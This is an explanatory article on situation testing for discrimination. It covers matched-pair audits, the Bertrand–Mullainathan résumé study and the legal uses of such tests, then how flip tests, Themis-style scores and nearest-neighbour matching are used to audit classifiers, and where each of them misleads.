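# Naive situation testing for individual discrimination: how matched pairs are used to test a classifier, and where they mislead

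## What situation testing is and where it came from

Situation testing detects discrimination by having two people make the same request to the same decision-maker and comparing what each of them gets. The two match in everything relevant except their race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. *Identifying Discrimination at Work* (Pager and Western, 2012) describes a study in New York City in which a Black tester, Joe, and a white tester, Simon, asked about the same sales job at a clothing store, with equivalent résumés. The employer told Joe that she had just filled the position and would call people in for interviews if the new hire did not work out. A Latino tester, Josue, received much the same answer. Simon, who came after Joe, learned that he could start at ten the next morning. The employer appeared to treat all three fairly, and Joe would have had no reason to be suspicious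 if he had not been able to compare his experience with the others'.

Race is the protected attribute here, a characteristic on which the law forbids unfavourable treatment. Joe is the complainant, the person whose treatment is in question. Simon is the comparator, the person from another group whose result suggests how the decision might have gone. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024) point out in *Mutatis Mutandis* that the comparator can be fictitious. They also spell out the question behind every discrimination claim, which is whether the decision would have been the same had the complainant belonged to the other group. Nobody can observe that directly, since Joe cannot walk in again as a white man, so the comparator serves as a substitute.

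That question is about individual discrimination because it concerns one person. Group discrimination concerns how a decision-maker treats members of a protected group as a whole, and one can occur without the other. Suppose a bank approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women. The gap may be a reason to worry, but no particular woman can tell from it whether the bank would have approved her as a man. Equal approval rates would not rule out individual discrimination either, because the bank could reject some women whom it would have approved as men and approve enough other women to keep the rates equal.

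### Testers in person, applications on paper

British public bodies commissioned the first large study of this kind, on racial discrimination in jobs and housing, in the late 1960s (Neven, Ringelheim and van der Plancke, 2022). The method spread in the United States from the 1970s. Riach and Rich, in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, trace it to the sociologist Daniel, who in 1968 reported on matched pairs of actors looking for homes and work in England. Researchers have never agreed on the terms. British researchers often called a test with live applicants a situation test, Americans called it an audit, and the written version became known as a correspondence test. Some later writers use "situation testing" for all of these.

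In an audit, researchers control whatever they can make equal between two people. For their studies in Milwaukee and New York, Pager and Western describe testers aged 21 to 24, matched on height, weight, attractiveness, verbal skill and manner. The researchers gave them invented résumés with identical schooling and experience, swapped the résumés between testers, and trained everyone together. Testers have to arrive some time apart, perhaps half an hour to an hour, and a real applicant may take the job in between. Riach and Rich report that many researchers alternate who goes first, while others always send the minority tester first, so that a job lost in the interval cannot inflate the measured discrimination. It matters that Simon came last because, if the clothing store had really filled its vacancy before Joe asked, it is hard to see why it had one for Simon.

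Testers are hard to match because no two people are the same. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman called matching the "Achilles heel" of the method, because researchers could not defend or even fully state their criteria for pairing people. Testers also know what the study is for and may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the expected result. Daniel dealt with this by hiring professional actors, arguing that a good character actor would play an archbishop better than the Archbishop of Canterbury would.

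In 1969 two other British researchers, Jowell and Prescott-Clarke, replaced the actors with pairs of written applications, which they sent to advertised vacancies. Written applications involve no demeanour to match and no tester with a motive, and researchers can publish the letters for anyone to inspect. But an employer would notice the same letter arriving under two names, so researchers have to write two different letters of equal merit and alternate which group each letter represents.

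Tests that use written applications have their own limitations. They must convey the applicant's group through a cue, which is a sign, such as a first name, that indicates membership without stating it. They usually end at the invitation to interview. They also suit office jobs better than work as a busboy or labourer, where, as Pager and Western remark, a mailed résumé would look out of place. Heckman and Siegelman raise a further objection that applies to both written and in-person tests, which is that applicants who match on everything visible may still come from groups whose unseen qualities have different distributions.

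### The experiment with Emily and Lakisha

The standard example is an experiment Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. To create plausible résumés that didn't belong to real people, they took real ones from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced Boston schools and employers with Chicago ones and vice versa.

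The researchers used birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to pick the first names whose frequency differed most by race. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they would guess. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not hear them as African-American names, although both are distinctively so by frequency. For most advertisements, the researchers then selected two stronger and two weaker résumés and randomly gave an African-American name to one of each pair.

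Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45 per cent. The gap of 3.20 percentage points is far larger than chance would explain. A white applicant could expect one callback for every ten applications, and an African-American applicant one for every fifteen. A white name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight extra years of experience on the résumé. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent under white names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent under African-American names, an increase that could be due to chance.

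It is easy to misremember this as an experiment in which each employer saw one résumé twice. No employer did. The four résumés for an advertisement differed from one another, and the random draw did the matching: over thousands of applications, the résumés under each set of names were alike on average. The result is therefore about employers in general. For single advertisements the picture is much murkier:

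| Outcome for the advertisement | Share of advertisements |
|---|---|
| No applicant called back | 83.4% |
| Equal numbers called back from each group | 4.8% |
| White names favoured | 8.4% |
| African-American names favoured | 3.5% |

Among employers who treated the groups unequally, nearly three in ten favoured the African-American names. Some may have done so deliberately, but more likely the particular résumés, or luck, decided many of these cases. If so, they must also have decided some of the cases that favoured the white names. Pager and Western likewise point out that a fair employer who has to choose between two equally good live testers will pick the white one half the time. Someone building a case against one company therefore has to test that company repeatedly.

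Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged other limits. They measured callbacks, not job offers or wages, and some employers may not have noticed the names. A name can also suggest social class, although they found little relation between a name's callback rate and the education of the mothers who typically chose it.

### What a test proves in court

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and American law makes nearly the same distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everybody that puts a protected group at a disadvantage and lacks an adequate justification. A minimum height for a job is a standard example, since it excludes more women than men.

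A matched pair tests for direct discrimination. It can hardly detect indirect discrimination, because the matching removes the differences through which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. If a man and a woman of the same height apply to an employer with a height rule, both pass or both fail. To prove indirect discrimination, a claimant generally needs figures for whole groups. Mealha (2026), in *Proving Discrimination*, a set of seminar slides on EU law, lists the judgments on such figures, including rulings on whether a difference is significant and whether it is fortuitous or short-lived.

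Tests can still matter in a dispute that begins with a neutral rule, by showing that officials bend it. Freiberg and Squires (2015), in *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing*, describe a case in which testing turned an apparent question of impact into one of intent. A suburban rental-assistance programme in the New York region gave preference to residents. When a white tester posing as a non-resident called, an employee suggested she might move to the town and mailed her an application. Black and Latino testers with the same story got no application and were told to apply where they lived.

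Courts take an interest in such tests because discrimination is hard to prove by other means. Ringelheim explains in *The burden of proof in anti-discrimination proceedings* that discrimination often leaves no material trace, and that where documents do exist, the discriminator usually has them. European law therefore shares the burden of proof. Once the claimant shows facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant must prove otherwise. Some national jurisdictions accept situation tests as evidence, according to *Procedural issues in non-discrimination law*, a chapter of the Handbook on European non-discrimination law. American lawyers speak of a prima facie case, a first showing that is enough unless the other side answers it. An employer can answer with a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason for the rejection.

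It makes sense to treat a test as only a first showing of discrimination, because a pair rules out only the explanations that the tester thought to match. The employer may know of others, such as a vacancy that reopened in the afternoon or a line on one résumé that matters in this trade but that no outsider would have noticed. The employer also holds the records that could confirm such an explanation, so it is reasonable to ask the employer to provide one. Testing can also help defendants. In *Richardson v. Howard* (1983), a housing case that Freiberg and Squires quote, a federal appeals court observed that testers' evidence benefits unbiased landlords by quickly dispelling false claims.

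In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed testers to sue when a housing provider had given them false information. Appeals courts have split on whether job testers can sue. *The Use of Undercover Testers to Identify and Eliminate Discrimination* (Fitzsimmons, McMurrer and colleagues, 2010), a report for the Iowa Civil Rights Commission, contrasts a 1994 ruling against testers in Washington, D.C., with a 2000 ruling for them in the Seventh Circuit, and describes the issue as unresolved. The argument against letting them sue is that a person who never wanted the job has lost nothing by not getting it. That argument does not apply when tests are used to support a real applicant's complaint, and in 2006 the Seventh Circuit held that résumé tests could support a race-discrimination suit under Title VII, the main federal statute on discrimination at work. Political opposition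 has been a larger obstacle to testing than these legal questions. When the federal employment commission announced a pilot testing programme in 1997, Congress made the agency's funding conditional on dropping it.

The European Union's anti-discrimination framework in 2026 is still the pair of directives adopted in 2000. Chopin and Germaine (2026) report in *A comparative analysis of non-discrimination law in Europe 2025* that all 27 member states have amended their laws to comply, though discrepancies remain in how they apply them. Both directives prohibit direct and indirect discrimination. The one on racial and ethnic origin covers employment, education, housing and other goods and services, while the one on religion, age, disability and sexual orientation covers only employment and training. The first therefore applies when a lender's scoring program is tested for ethnic bias, but neither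 applies when the program is tested for bias against disabled borrowers, and that test depends on other law. The Commission proposed a wider directive in 2008. Devuyst (2025) reports in *The EU's Horizontal Equal Treatment Directive* that by November 2025 member states had blocked it for 17 years.

National practice varies a good deal, and Belgium has probably argued about it as much as any country. A 2018 law let Belgian labour inspectors make "mystery calls" to employers, but only where objective data already pointed to discrimination (L&E Global, *Belgium*, 2018). The Brussels Times' *'Mystery calls' unable to fight employment discrimination in Belgium* reported early results of four possible cases, two approvals and no recorded offence. The Belgian parliament voted to lower the threshold in March 2022. In March 2026 the Flemish government announced its own mystery calls, with fake applications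 that target bias over age and migration (Gilbert, *Flanders announces "mystery calls" initiative to uncloak hiring bias*, 2026).

### When the decision-maker is a classifier

Equality bodies have begun to use situation testing on software. At a 2024 training event, a speaker from the German anti-discrimination agency presented work on testing for digital discrimination, according to a summary by Equinet (2024), the European network of equality bodies. The software tested is often a classifier, a program that maps a person's record to a score or a decision, such as approve or reject.

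A classifier is in most ways easier to test than an employer. An employer might become suspicious of two nearly identical applications, but a classifier keeps no memory of earlier ones. The tester can therefore submit the same record twice with one entry changed, which Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do. Nobody fills the vacancy between the two submissions. Testers do not have to rehearse their demeanour, and no manager spends time interviewing people who do not want the job, which was one of the complaints in Congress. The tester can also run thousands of queries for the price of a few live visits. And if the program always returns the same output for the same input, a difference within a pair cannot be due to chance, whereas at the clothing store it could be.

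All this assumes that the tester can run the classifier. An outsider often cannot, and may have only a file of past decisions. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) searches such a file for people similar to each complainant, both inside and outside the protected group.

An employer who meets Joe sees that he is Black, but a classifier may never receive his race, because its developers left that column out. The tester then has no entry to change. Adding a race column that the program does not read and switching its value will produce identical decisions every time. This does not rule out discrimination, since the program may still pick up race from a postcode or a school. The tester can instead vary another cue to race, such as a name, but cannot make a useful synthetic pair of this kind if the record contains no such cue.

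### What makes a test naive

Alvarez and Ruggieri's *Mutatis Mutandis* formally defines the standard comparator. If the complainant has protected attribute *a* and other attributes *x*, a comparator is a record with a different protected attribute *a′* and other attributes *x′* within a small distance ε of *x*. When ε is zero, the two records differ only in the protected attribute. They call this the ceteris paribus comparator, from the Latin for "other things being equal".

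Situation testing is naive when the tester holds everything else fixed in this way and reads the difference in outcomes as the effect of the protected attribute, without a causal model of how that attribute shaped the rest of the record. "Naive" is a descriptive term here, not a legal one. The naive reading assumes that one can change a person's race or sex without changing anything else, which some scholars deny. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) makes the more modest point that an experimenter can vary only apparent race. The naive reading also assumes that the other attributes are unaffected by the protected one.

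In a correspondence study that second assumption does little harm. Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote the résumés themselves and assigned the names at random, so race had not affected the careers they described, and they could attribute the gap to the names without modelling anything. A real applicant's record, however, may have been affected by race or sex. Suppose a woman applies with ten years of experience but would have had fourteen if she were a man, because she took time out for children that a man in her place would not have taken. The naive test compares her with a man who also has ten. If the classifier rejects them both, the tester finds no difference and does not account for the four missing years.

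## Changing one attribute in a record and running the classifier again

A tester who can run the classifier can compare two versions of the same record instead of finding a second person. The two versions form a synthetic pair, and the record they come from is the base profile. Computer scientists usually call this method causal discrimination testing, counterfactual testing or flipping. *Fairway* (2020), a paper on building fair software, explicitly bases its version on situation testing.

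The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the base profiles, which can be real applications, invented ones or random combinations of permitted values.
2. Copy each profile and change only the protected attribute in the copy. If there are more than two groups, make a copy for each.
3. Submit all the versions to the same classifier.
4. Compare the decisions within each pair, and the scores too if the classifier reveals them.

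The choice of base profiles determines whom the result describes. According to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), Verma and Rubin made an opposite-gender copy of every applicant in a dataset and calculated the percentage of pairs with different predictions, so their result describes those applicants. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues tested software that ranks job candidates, using language models to write 100 base résumés and nine altered versions of each. They deliberately included candidates who did not suit the job. A sign of group membership can raise an unqualified person's ranking as well as lower a qualified person's, and a test confined to good candidates would miss the unqualified people who benefit. They also warn that a model asked to add only such a sign may change how qualified the candidate looks.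 Changing one attribute alone is trivial in a table, but in free text someone has to check that nothing else changed.

Write b(x, a) for the classifier's decision on a record with protected attribute *a* and other attributes *x*. The classifier passes if

b(x, a) = b(x, a′) for every x,

whichever two groups *a* and *a′* stand for. A single discordant pair, one whose two versions get different decisions, is enough to refute this. A million pairs that agree do not prove it unless they cover every possible record. For neural networks, *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes a way around this problem, which is to translate the condition into constraints for a mathematical solver. The solver can either certify the network or return a pair that breaks the condition.

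Suppose an employer's program gives applicants four points for each year of experience, ten for a degree and five for being male, and invites everyone with at least 50 points to an interview. Two women with degrees apply:

| Experience | Score as a woman | Score as a man | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 46 | 51 | Interview only as a man |
| 14 years | 66 | 71 | Interview either way |

The program deducts five points from both women's scores, but only the first loses an interview. A tester who saw only decisions would find nothing wrong in the second woman's case. If the employer later raised the threshold to 70, she would be rejected too, although a man with the same record would not be. Scores are therefore worth comparing wherever the tester can get them.

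The test has to compare a record's versions with each other, though, and it is easy to measure something else by mistake. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) presents a tool that trains a small neural network on a dataset and varies the protected attributes in each record. The tool averages the predicted probabilities over all versions of a record and calculates the entropy of that average, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In a test on US census data, 96.0 per cent of 500 records scored above the threshold of 0.1 bits. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari take this to mean that the model changes its prediction for nearly everyone, but the entropy is also high when the model is merely unsure. A network that gave every version of a record a 90 per cent chance of the same outcome would score 0.47 bits, although the protected attributes had made no difference. The paper also reports the ratio of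 the lowest to the highest predicted probability among a record's versions, which does not have this flaw. On a German credit dataset, the entropy measure flags all 200 records tested, while only 3.5 per cent have a ratio below the paper's limit of four-fifths.

### The causal discrimination score

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, used the flip test to define a causal discrimination score, which is the share of all possible inputs for which changing only the chosen attribute changes the output. If the employer's program takes 0 to 20 years of experience, with or without a degree, there are 42 profiles. Sex changes the decision for two of them, nine years with a degree and twelve years without one, so the score is 2/42, or 4.8 per cent.

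The causal discrimination score can be high even when every group is approved at the same rate. *Themis* (Angell, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a short program that decides loans for applicants of invented races. It approves green and orange applicants if they earn more than $50,000. It approves everyone else unless they earn between $50,000 and $100,000. Each race therefore gets loans in two of the three income brackets, and if the brackets are equally common, the approval rates are identical. Yet race decides the outcome in the two lower brackets, so the true score is two-thirds. The researchers' tool, also called Themis, estimated it at 66.9 per cent.

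Themis has to estimate because real programs accept far too many inputs to try them all. The user supplies a schema, which is a list of the attributes and their permitted values. Themis draws the unprotected attributes at random, with every value equally likely, and then runs the program with each value of the protected attribute until the output changes or the values run out. It stores every result so that it never runs the same input twice. After *r* profiles, of which a share *p* has shown a change, the margin of error is

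z √(p(1 − p)/r),

where *z* depends on the desired confidence (2.58 for 99 per cent). Themis stops when the margin is small enough. For a margin of five percentage points at 99 per cent confidence, it needs at most 664 profiles, however many are possible.

A user may also want to find every set of attributes whose score exceeds some threshold, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Themis prunes this search. If changing race alone alters the output for 75 per cent of inputs, then changing race, age or both must alter it for at least 75 per cent, so Themis doesn't need to test the larger set. Galhotra and colleagues report that pruning reduced the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average, though a few very large reductions dominate that average and the geometric mean is 26. Pruning doesn't help a user who wants to test only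 for sex.

Themis was tried on 20 classifiers trained either on the census data, to predict incomes above $50,000, or on the German credit data. Twelve of the classifiers came from research on avoiding discrimination. One was a decision tree designed not to discriminate by gender, and its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points. But changing gender alone altered the prediction for 11.27 per cent of inputs, and changing race alone altered it for 38.40 per cent. For several classifiers built without any attempt at fairness, changing either attribute altered almost no predictions.

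These figures are less precise than they look. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap between groups cannot exceed the causal discrimination score, but for one classifier they report a gap of 8.90 per cent and a score of 7.20 per cent, presumably because of sampling error.

In their results, changing race and country together altered an ordinary classifier's output for 98.1 per cent of inputs, while changing race alone altered it for 0.05 per cent. The abstract says that techniques for removing discrimination at times discriminated against as much as 98 per cent of inputs, but this classifier used no such technique. The census data has 42 values for country and five for race, so each record has 209 alternatives, and the score counts a record if any of them changes the output. A single odd combination could account for nearly the whole figure. A score for an attribute with many values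 is therefore not comparable with a score for sex, and neither shows which group is treated worse.

### Programs that search for discordant pairs

Random sampling is the right way to estimate a share, but it is a slow way to collect discordant pairs for debugging or retraining the classifier. Later tools, known as generators, search where such pairs are common. Aequitas, an early one, starts with random inputs and then makes small changes to every discriminatory input it finds, to look for more nearby. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, reports that another generator, which analyses the paths through a program, produced 3.72 times as many successful test cases as Themis. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, start from records in which the protected attribute seems to weigh heavily in the decision, then recombine and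 mutate them over many generations. Their method needs less than 0.2 seconds per discriminatory record. All of these generators work without access to the classifier's internals. Others need that access, for example to use the gradients of a neural network, which show how its output responds to small changes in each input.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) adds a layer to existing generators. A typical generator takes two records that differ only in one attribute, such as age, and makes the same random changes to their other entries until the classifier treats the two records differently. Du and Chen observed that some of these entries matter much more than others. In one neural network trained on the census data, the effect of age depended heavily on marital status and hardly at all on education.

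The tool CausalFT first estimates a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which, from the training data. It then picks the attribute that the protected one affects directly and most strongly. For race in a dataset of law students, it picks the law school admission test score, on which race has an estimated effect of 4.75, compared with 2.29 for the next attribute.

CausalFT then treats the chosen attribute as protected too. The two records may differ in both attributes, and the generator varies only the others. In one of Du and Chen's examples, the records have ages coded as 25 and 11 and weekly hours coded as 7 and 1. If the classifier treats these two differently, age may not be the reason, because the hours differ as well. CausalFT therefore finishes by searching the original data for a record that matches one of the two in everything except age and gets a different decision,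 such as one with age 17 and hours still 7. If it finds no match, it discards the record.

Du and Chen combined CausalFT with six generators and tested it on eight datasets and four kinds of model. The combination did better than the generator alone in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons. It found up to 420 more discriminatory records and added at most about 270 seconds. The test is still naive, because the causal graph only guides the search and every pair that counts differs in a single attribute.

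Counts like these depend more on how well the tool searches than on how much the classifier discriminates. The tool found the extra 420 records by searching better, and the classifier was no more discriminatory than before. A report of thousands of discriminatory inputs therefore means little unless it also states how many inputs the tool tried and how it chose them. Du and Chen's datasets allow between 9.2 million and 4 quadrillion different records, so thousands may be a tiny share of the possible inputs.

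### Classifiers that never receive the attribute

Suppose the employer replaces the five-point bonus for men with a five-point deduction for anyone whose résumé mentions a women's college. The program no longer uses the applicant's sex, so changing that entry has no effect, as with the unused race column in the previous section. The causal discrimination score for sex is therefore zero, although the deduction falls almost entirely on women. Yashwant and colleagues describe a similar case at Amazon, where an internal recruiting tool learned to penalise résumés that contained the word "women's".

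A classifier that does not use the protected attribute always passes this test, because changing the attribute cannot change its output. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) calls the standard it meets "fairness through unawareness". In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) discuss a simulated employer that hires based on work experience and hair length, both of which correlate with gender in the data. They note that flipping gender is "not an option" there because the model does not use it, so they compare women with similar men instead.

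Before running any pairs, the tester should therefore find out which inputs the classifier receives. The flip test is informative only if the protected attribute is among them. Agreement within the pairs then means that the attribute made no difference on those records, even though the classifier could have used it. In the women's-college version, the tester could still delete the college from the résumé and resubmit it. That would be a good test of the college, but whether it also tests sex depends on how closely the two are correlated, and the same problem arises with names.

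### Impossible and improbable records

Changing one entry can also produce a record of a person who could not exist. The census data lists each person's position in the household, such as "husband" or "wife". Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024), in *FairLay-ML*, describe a male cleaner, listed as a husband, who works 80 hours a week. Their classifier predicted a high income for him, but a low one when they changed his sex to female. This is not clear evidence of discrimination, because the altered record describes a female husband, and the data has practically no examples of one. When they also changed "husband" to "wife", the prediction went back to high.

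Yu and colleagues then checked 100 randomly chosen pairs by hand, adjusting whatever else needed to change. Simple flipping had flagged as discriminatory 20.4 per cent of the pairs they judged harmless (consistent with 10 out of 49) and missed 27.5 per cent of those they judged discriminatory (consistent with 14 out of 51). The misses are probably more worrying, because a tester at least looks at the pairs that the test flags.

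Strictly speaking, the cleaner's case does break the condition, because the classifier changed its answer when only the sex entry changed. But it is unclear whether any real woman would ever be worse off as a result.

How often flipping an attribute produces a record that makes no sense depends on the data. Dahal, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *TabChange*, searched several datasets for rules that the records follow and counted how many altered records still obeyed them. In COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, all of them did after a change of race and 99.4 per cent after a change of sex. In the German credit data, only 45 per cent did after a change of sex. Their tool measures how strongly an attribute is related to each of the others. It is meant to flip the attribute alone if the relations are weak, and otherwise to adjust the related entries too. It classed sex in the credit data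 as weakly related and flipped it, but more than half of the resulting records broke the rules. Some of those rules may be coincidences, since the dataset covers only 1,000 people, but a weak statistical relation does not guarantee that a flipped record will make sense.

The obvious fix is to change the dependent entries as well, as *Fairness Invariants* (2026) does for some of the programs it tests. Replacing "husband" with "wife" is uncontroversial, but it is hard to say which other entries should change. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to turn a man's record into that of a realistic and closely comparable woman who would get a worse decision, and nine succeeded. Classmates wrote twelve reviews of these records. All twelve called the records realistic, but six said they differed too much from the original man's. One student, for instance, had changed the level of education. A tester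 who adjusts education or working hours has to make an assumption about how sex affects them, so the test is no longer naive.

Other records are possible in principle but resemble nobody who would apply. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) complain in *Latent Imitator* that earlier generators produce cases such as a loan to a ten-year-old. Themis draws each attribute separately, so it can combine an age of 19 with a doctorate and three grown children if the schema includes those attributes. Black and colleagues prefer records that resemble the training data because a model's response to them is more likely to be reliable. The classifier's outputs for records unlike that data are arbitrary, and a difference within a pair may reflect only that.

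Odd records also distort the score. The employer's program had a causal discrimination score of 4.8 per cent because two of 42 profiles were affected. If 30 per cent of actual applicants have one of those profiles, a degree and nine years of experience, sex matters for at least 30 per cent of applicants, but it matters for none if no applicant has either profile. Galhotra and colleagues define a separate score for a limited set of inputs, such as a bank's own customers, and Themis can calculate it if the user supplies the inputs. They also warn that restricting a test to realistic inputs can hide discrimination that a wider search would reveal.

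Real applications are the natural base profiles for investigating a complaint or estimating how many people a classifier harms. To find faults before anyone has applied, it makes sense to search more widely. Xiao and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. They train a generative model to produce records that resemble the data, then search near the boundary between approval and rejection, where a small alteration is most likely to change the decision. Even when the base profile is a real record, the altered copy can still combine attributes that don't fit together, such as "female" and "husband".

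### An experiment on the classifier, and only on the classifier

Despite these difficulties, the flip test has an advantage over comparing two different people because it is a true experiment. The tester sets the protected attribute, so nothing in the applicant's history can have influenced both that entry and the outcome. Every other input stays the same. If the classifier always returns the same output for the same input, only the changed entry can cause a difference in output. Otherwise, the tester has to repeat the runs. Two real applicants who match on every recorded attribute may still differ in something that the decision-maker saw but the file omits.

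The result applies only to the program that the tester ran. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari's tool, for example, trains its own network on the user's data instead of testing the user's classifier, and they acknowledge that a classifier in actual use may behave differently. The test also does not cover the rest of the decision process, such as a recruiter who overrules the program.

The tester changes an entry in a record, not a person's sex. The experiment therefore measures the entry's direct effect, which is its effect on the output when all other entries stay the same. Suppose the woman from the previous section, who has ten years of experience but would have had fourteen if she were a man, has no degree. The employer's original program gives her 40 points and gives the copy of her record marked male 45. It rejects both, so the tester records no change in the decision. If she were a man, she would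 have had 61 points and an interview. The flip test finds only five of the 21 missing points, because the other 16 come from four years of experience that are missing from both versions of her record.

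## Finding matched people in past decisions

A tester who cannot run the classifier, such as a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer, may still have a file of past decisions made by a human or a classifier. The tester can search it for matched records, which are records of different people who are similar on the chosen attributes but differ in the protected one. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that a tester can also search a classifier's training data, to stop the classifier from learning discriminatory patterns.

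Comparing a complainant with one matched person proves little, because a bank that refused a woman and approved a man with a similar record may also have refused another man just like him. In *k-NN as an Implementation of Situation Testing for Discrimination Discovery and Prevention* (2011), Luong, Ruggieri and Turini therefore compared each complainant with several people from each group. Most later work on matched records starts from their method.

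### The nearest-neighbour method

Suppose a bank has refused a woman a loan, and a tester wants to know whether her sex played a part. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the attributes on which people have to be similar, and a distance that turns the differences between two records into one number.
2. Find the *k* other women in the file whose records are nearest to hers, and the *k* nearest men.
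3. Count the refusals in each set.
4. Subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's, and flag the case if the result reaches a threshold τ.

If the bank refused *r*₁ of the women and *r*₀ of the men, the score is

Δ = r₁/k − r₀/k.

With *k* = 10, if seven of the women and three of the men were refused, the score is 0.4. The method flags the complainant at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Luong and colleagues took the threshold from discrimination law where the law supplies one, and otherwise left it to the analyst. They also proposed reversing the flagged decisions before training a new classifier on the file. Pappadà and Pauli (2022) explain in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* that choosing the threshold then means balancing accuracy against the discrimination that remains.

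Lenders (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, proposes leaving other women out of the comparison, since the question is how the bank would have treated this woman as a man. But Lenders also gives an example in which leaving them out would wrongly suggest discrimination. An employer makes offers to 80 per cent of a group of equally capable men and women, regardless of sex. A rejected woman's male neighbours mostly have offers, so she looks like a victim of discrimination. Her female neighbours mostly have offers too, and subtracting their offer rate from the men's would bring her score to about zero.

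To compensate, Lenders raises the threshold. The thesis calculates the same score for men with unfavourable decisions, on the assumption that they were not discriminated against, and sets the threshold at the highest of these scores, excluding outliers. *From Laws to Algorithms*, by Iritie and Lenders, later criticised this assumption because the decision-maker may have favoured some men. It went back to using both sets of neighbours and replaced the threshold with a test of statistical significance.

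### Calculating a distance by hand

Pappadà and Pauli describe the distance in the 2011 method as one of Gower's type, after the statistician John Gower. Such a distance compares two records one attribute at a time. A common version works like this:

- For a numerical attribute, divide the difference between the two values by the range of values in the file.
- For a categorical attribute, count 0 if the values are the same and 1 if they differ.
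- For an ordinal attribute, whose values have an order but no units, divide the number of steps between the two values by the number of steps from lowest to highest.

The total distance is the sum of these numbers. Some versions take the average instead, which does not change who is nearest.

Suppose incomes in the bank's file run from $20,000 to $100,000, and the bank records savings as none, low, medium or high. The distance between the complainant and one of the men is then 0.43:

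| Attribute | Woman | Man | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $48,000 | 8,000 / 80,000 | 0.10 |
| Purpose of loan | Car | Car | Same | 0 |
| Savings | Low | Medium | 1 step of 3 | 0.33 |
| Total | | | | 0.43 |

A second man has exactly her income and savings but wants the money for home repairs. His distance is 1, so the method ranks the first man as more similar to her, although he earns more and has more saved than she does. A different purpose counts for as much as an income gap of $80,000. Nobody chose this weighting, which follows from the scaling, and probably nobody at the bank would agree with it.

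The scaling also depends on who else is in the file. If one applicant with an income of $1,020,000 is added, the range becomes a million dollars and the scaled value of the $8,000 gap falls from 0.10 to 0.008. Income then hardly affects who counts as a neighbour.

### Which attributes may count

The distance should include only attributes that the decision-maker may lawfully take into account. Lenders illustrates the difficulty with four loan applicants:

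| Applicant | Race | Postcode | Credit history | Loan amount | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 1234AZ | Defaulted | 20,000 to 30,000 | Refused |
| 2 | Black | 1234AZ | Never defaulted | 20,000 to 30,000 | Approved |
| 3 | White | 4567BY | Never defaulted | 20,000 to 30,000 | Approved |
| 4 | White | 4567BY | Defaulted | 10,000 to 20,000 | Approved |

The distance used to match applicants clearly has to exclude race and include credit history. Whether to include postcode is harder to decide, because it may indicate something about an applicant's means but may also act as a proxy for race, as it did in redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there.

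Suppose a bank refuses everyone in a mostly Black postcode. If the matching uses postcode, a Black complainant's closest white matches will be the few white people who live there. The bank refused them too, so the comparison shows no difference in treatment. If the matching ignores postcode, her white matches come from all over the city and the difference appears. Leaving out an attribute that the bank may lawfully use causes the opposite error. Without credit history, the method would compare an applicant who had defaulted with people who had always repaid, and the bank would appear to discriminate even though it could easily justify the difference.

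The law settles only some of these questions. Pappadà and Pauli observe that in the United States a jury may have to decide whether a characteristic is a lawful ground for treating people differently. They add that relying on even a lawful ground can perpetuate past discrimination if that discrimination caused the groups to differ.

### Similarity as a judgement about fairness

Choosing a distance means deciding which people deserve the same treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this choice the centre of a general definition of fairness, now known as individual fairness. They require a classifier to treat similar people similarly:

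D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here *d* is the distance between two people for the task at hand, and M(x) gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person *x*. *D* measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. For a decision to approve or refuse, *D* can be the difference between their chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60 per cent chance of a loan, the other must have a chance of between 50 and 70 per cent. People who are far apart may receive very different treatment.

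The definition does not specify the distance *d*. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, call the distance "the crux of the definition". They prefer the word "comparable" to "similar", because comparable people may differ in ways irrelevant to the task. Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to revision, and they expect that it would typically be imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. They admit that justifying it is one of the hardest parts of their approach.

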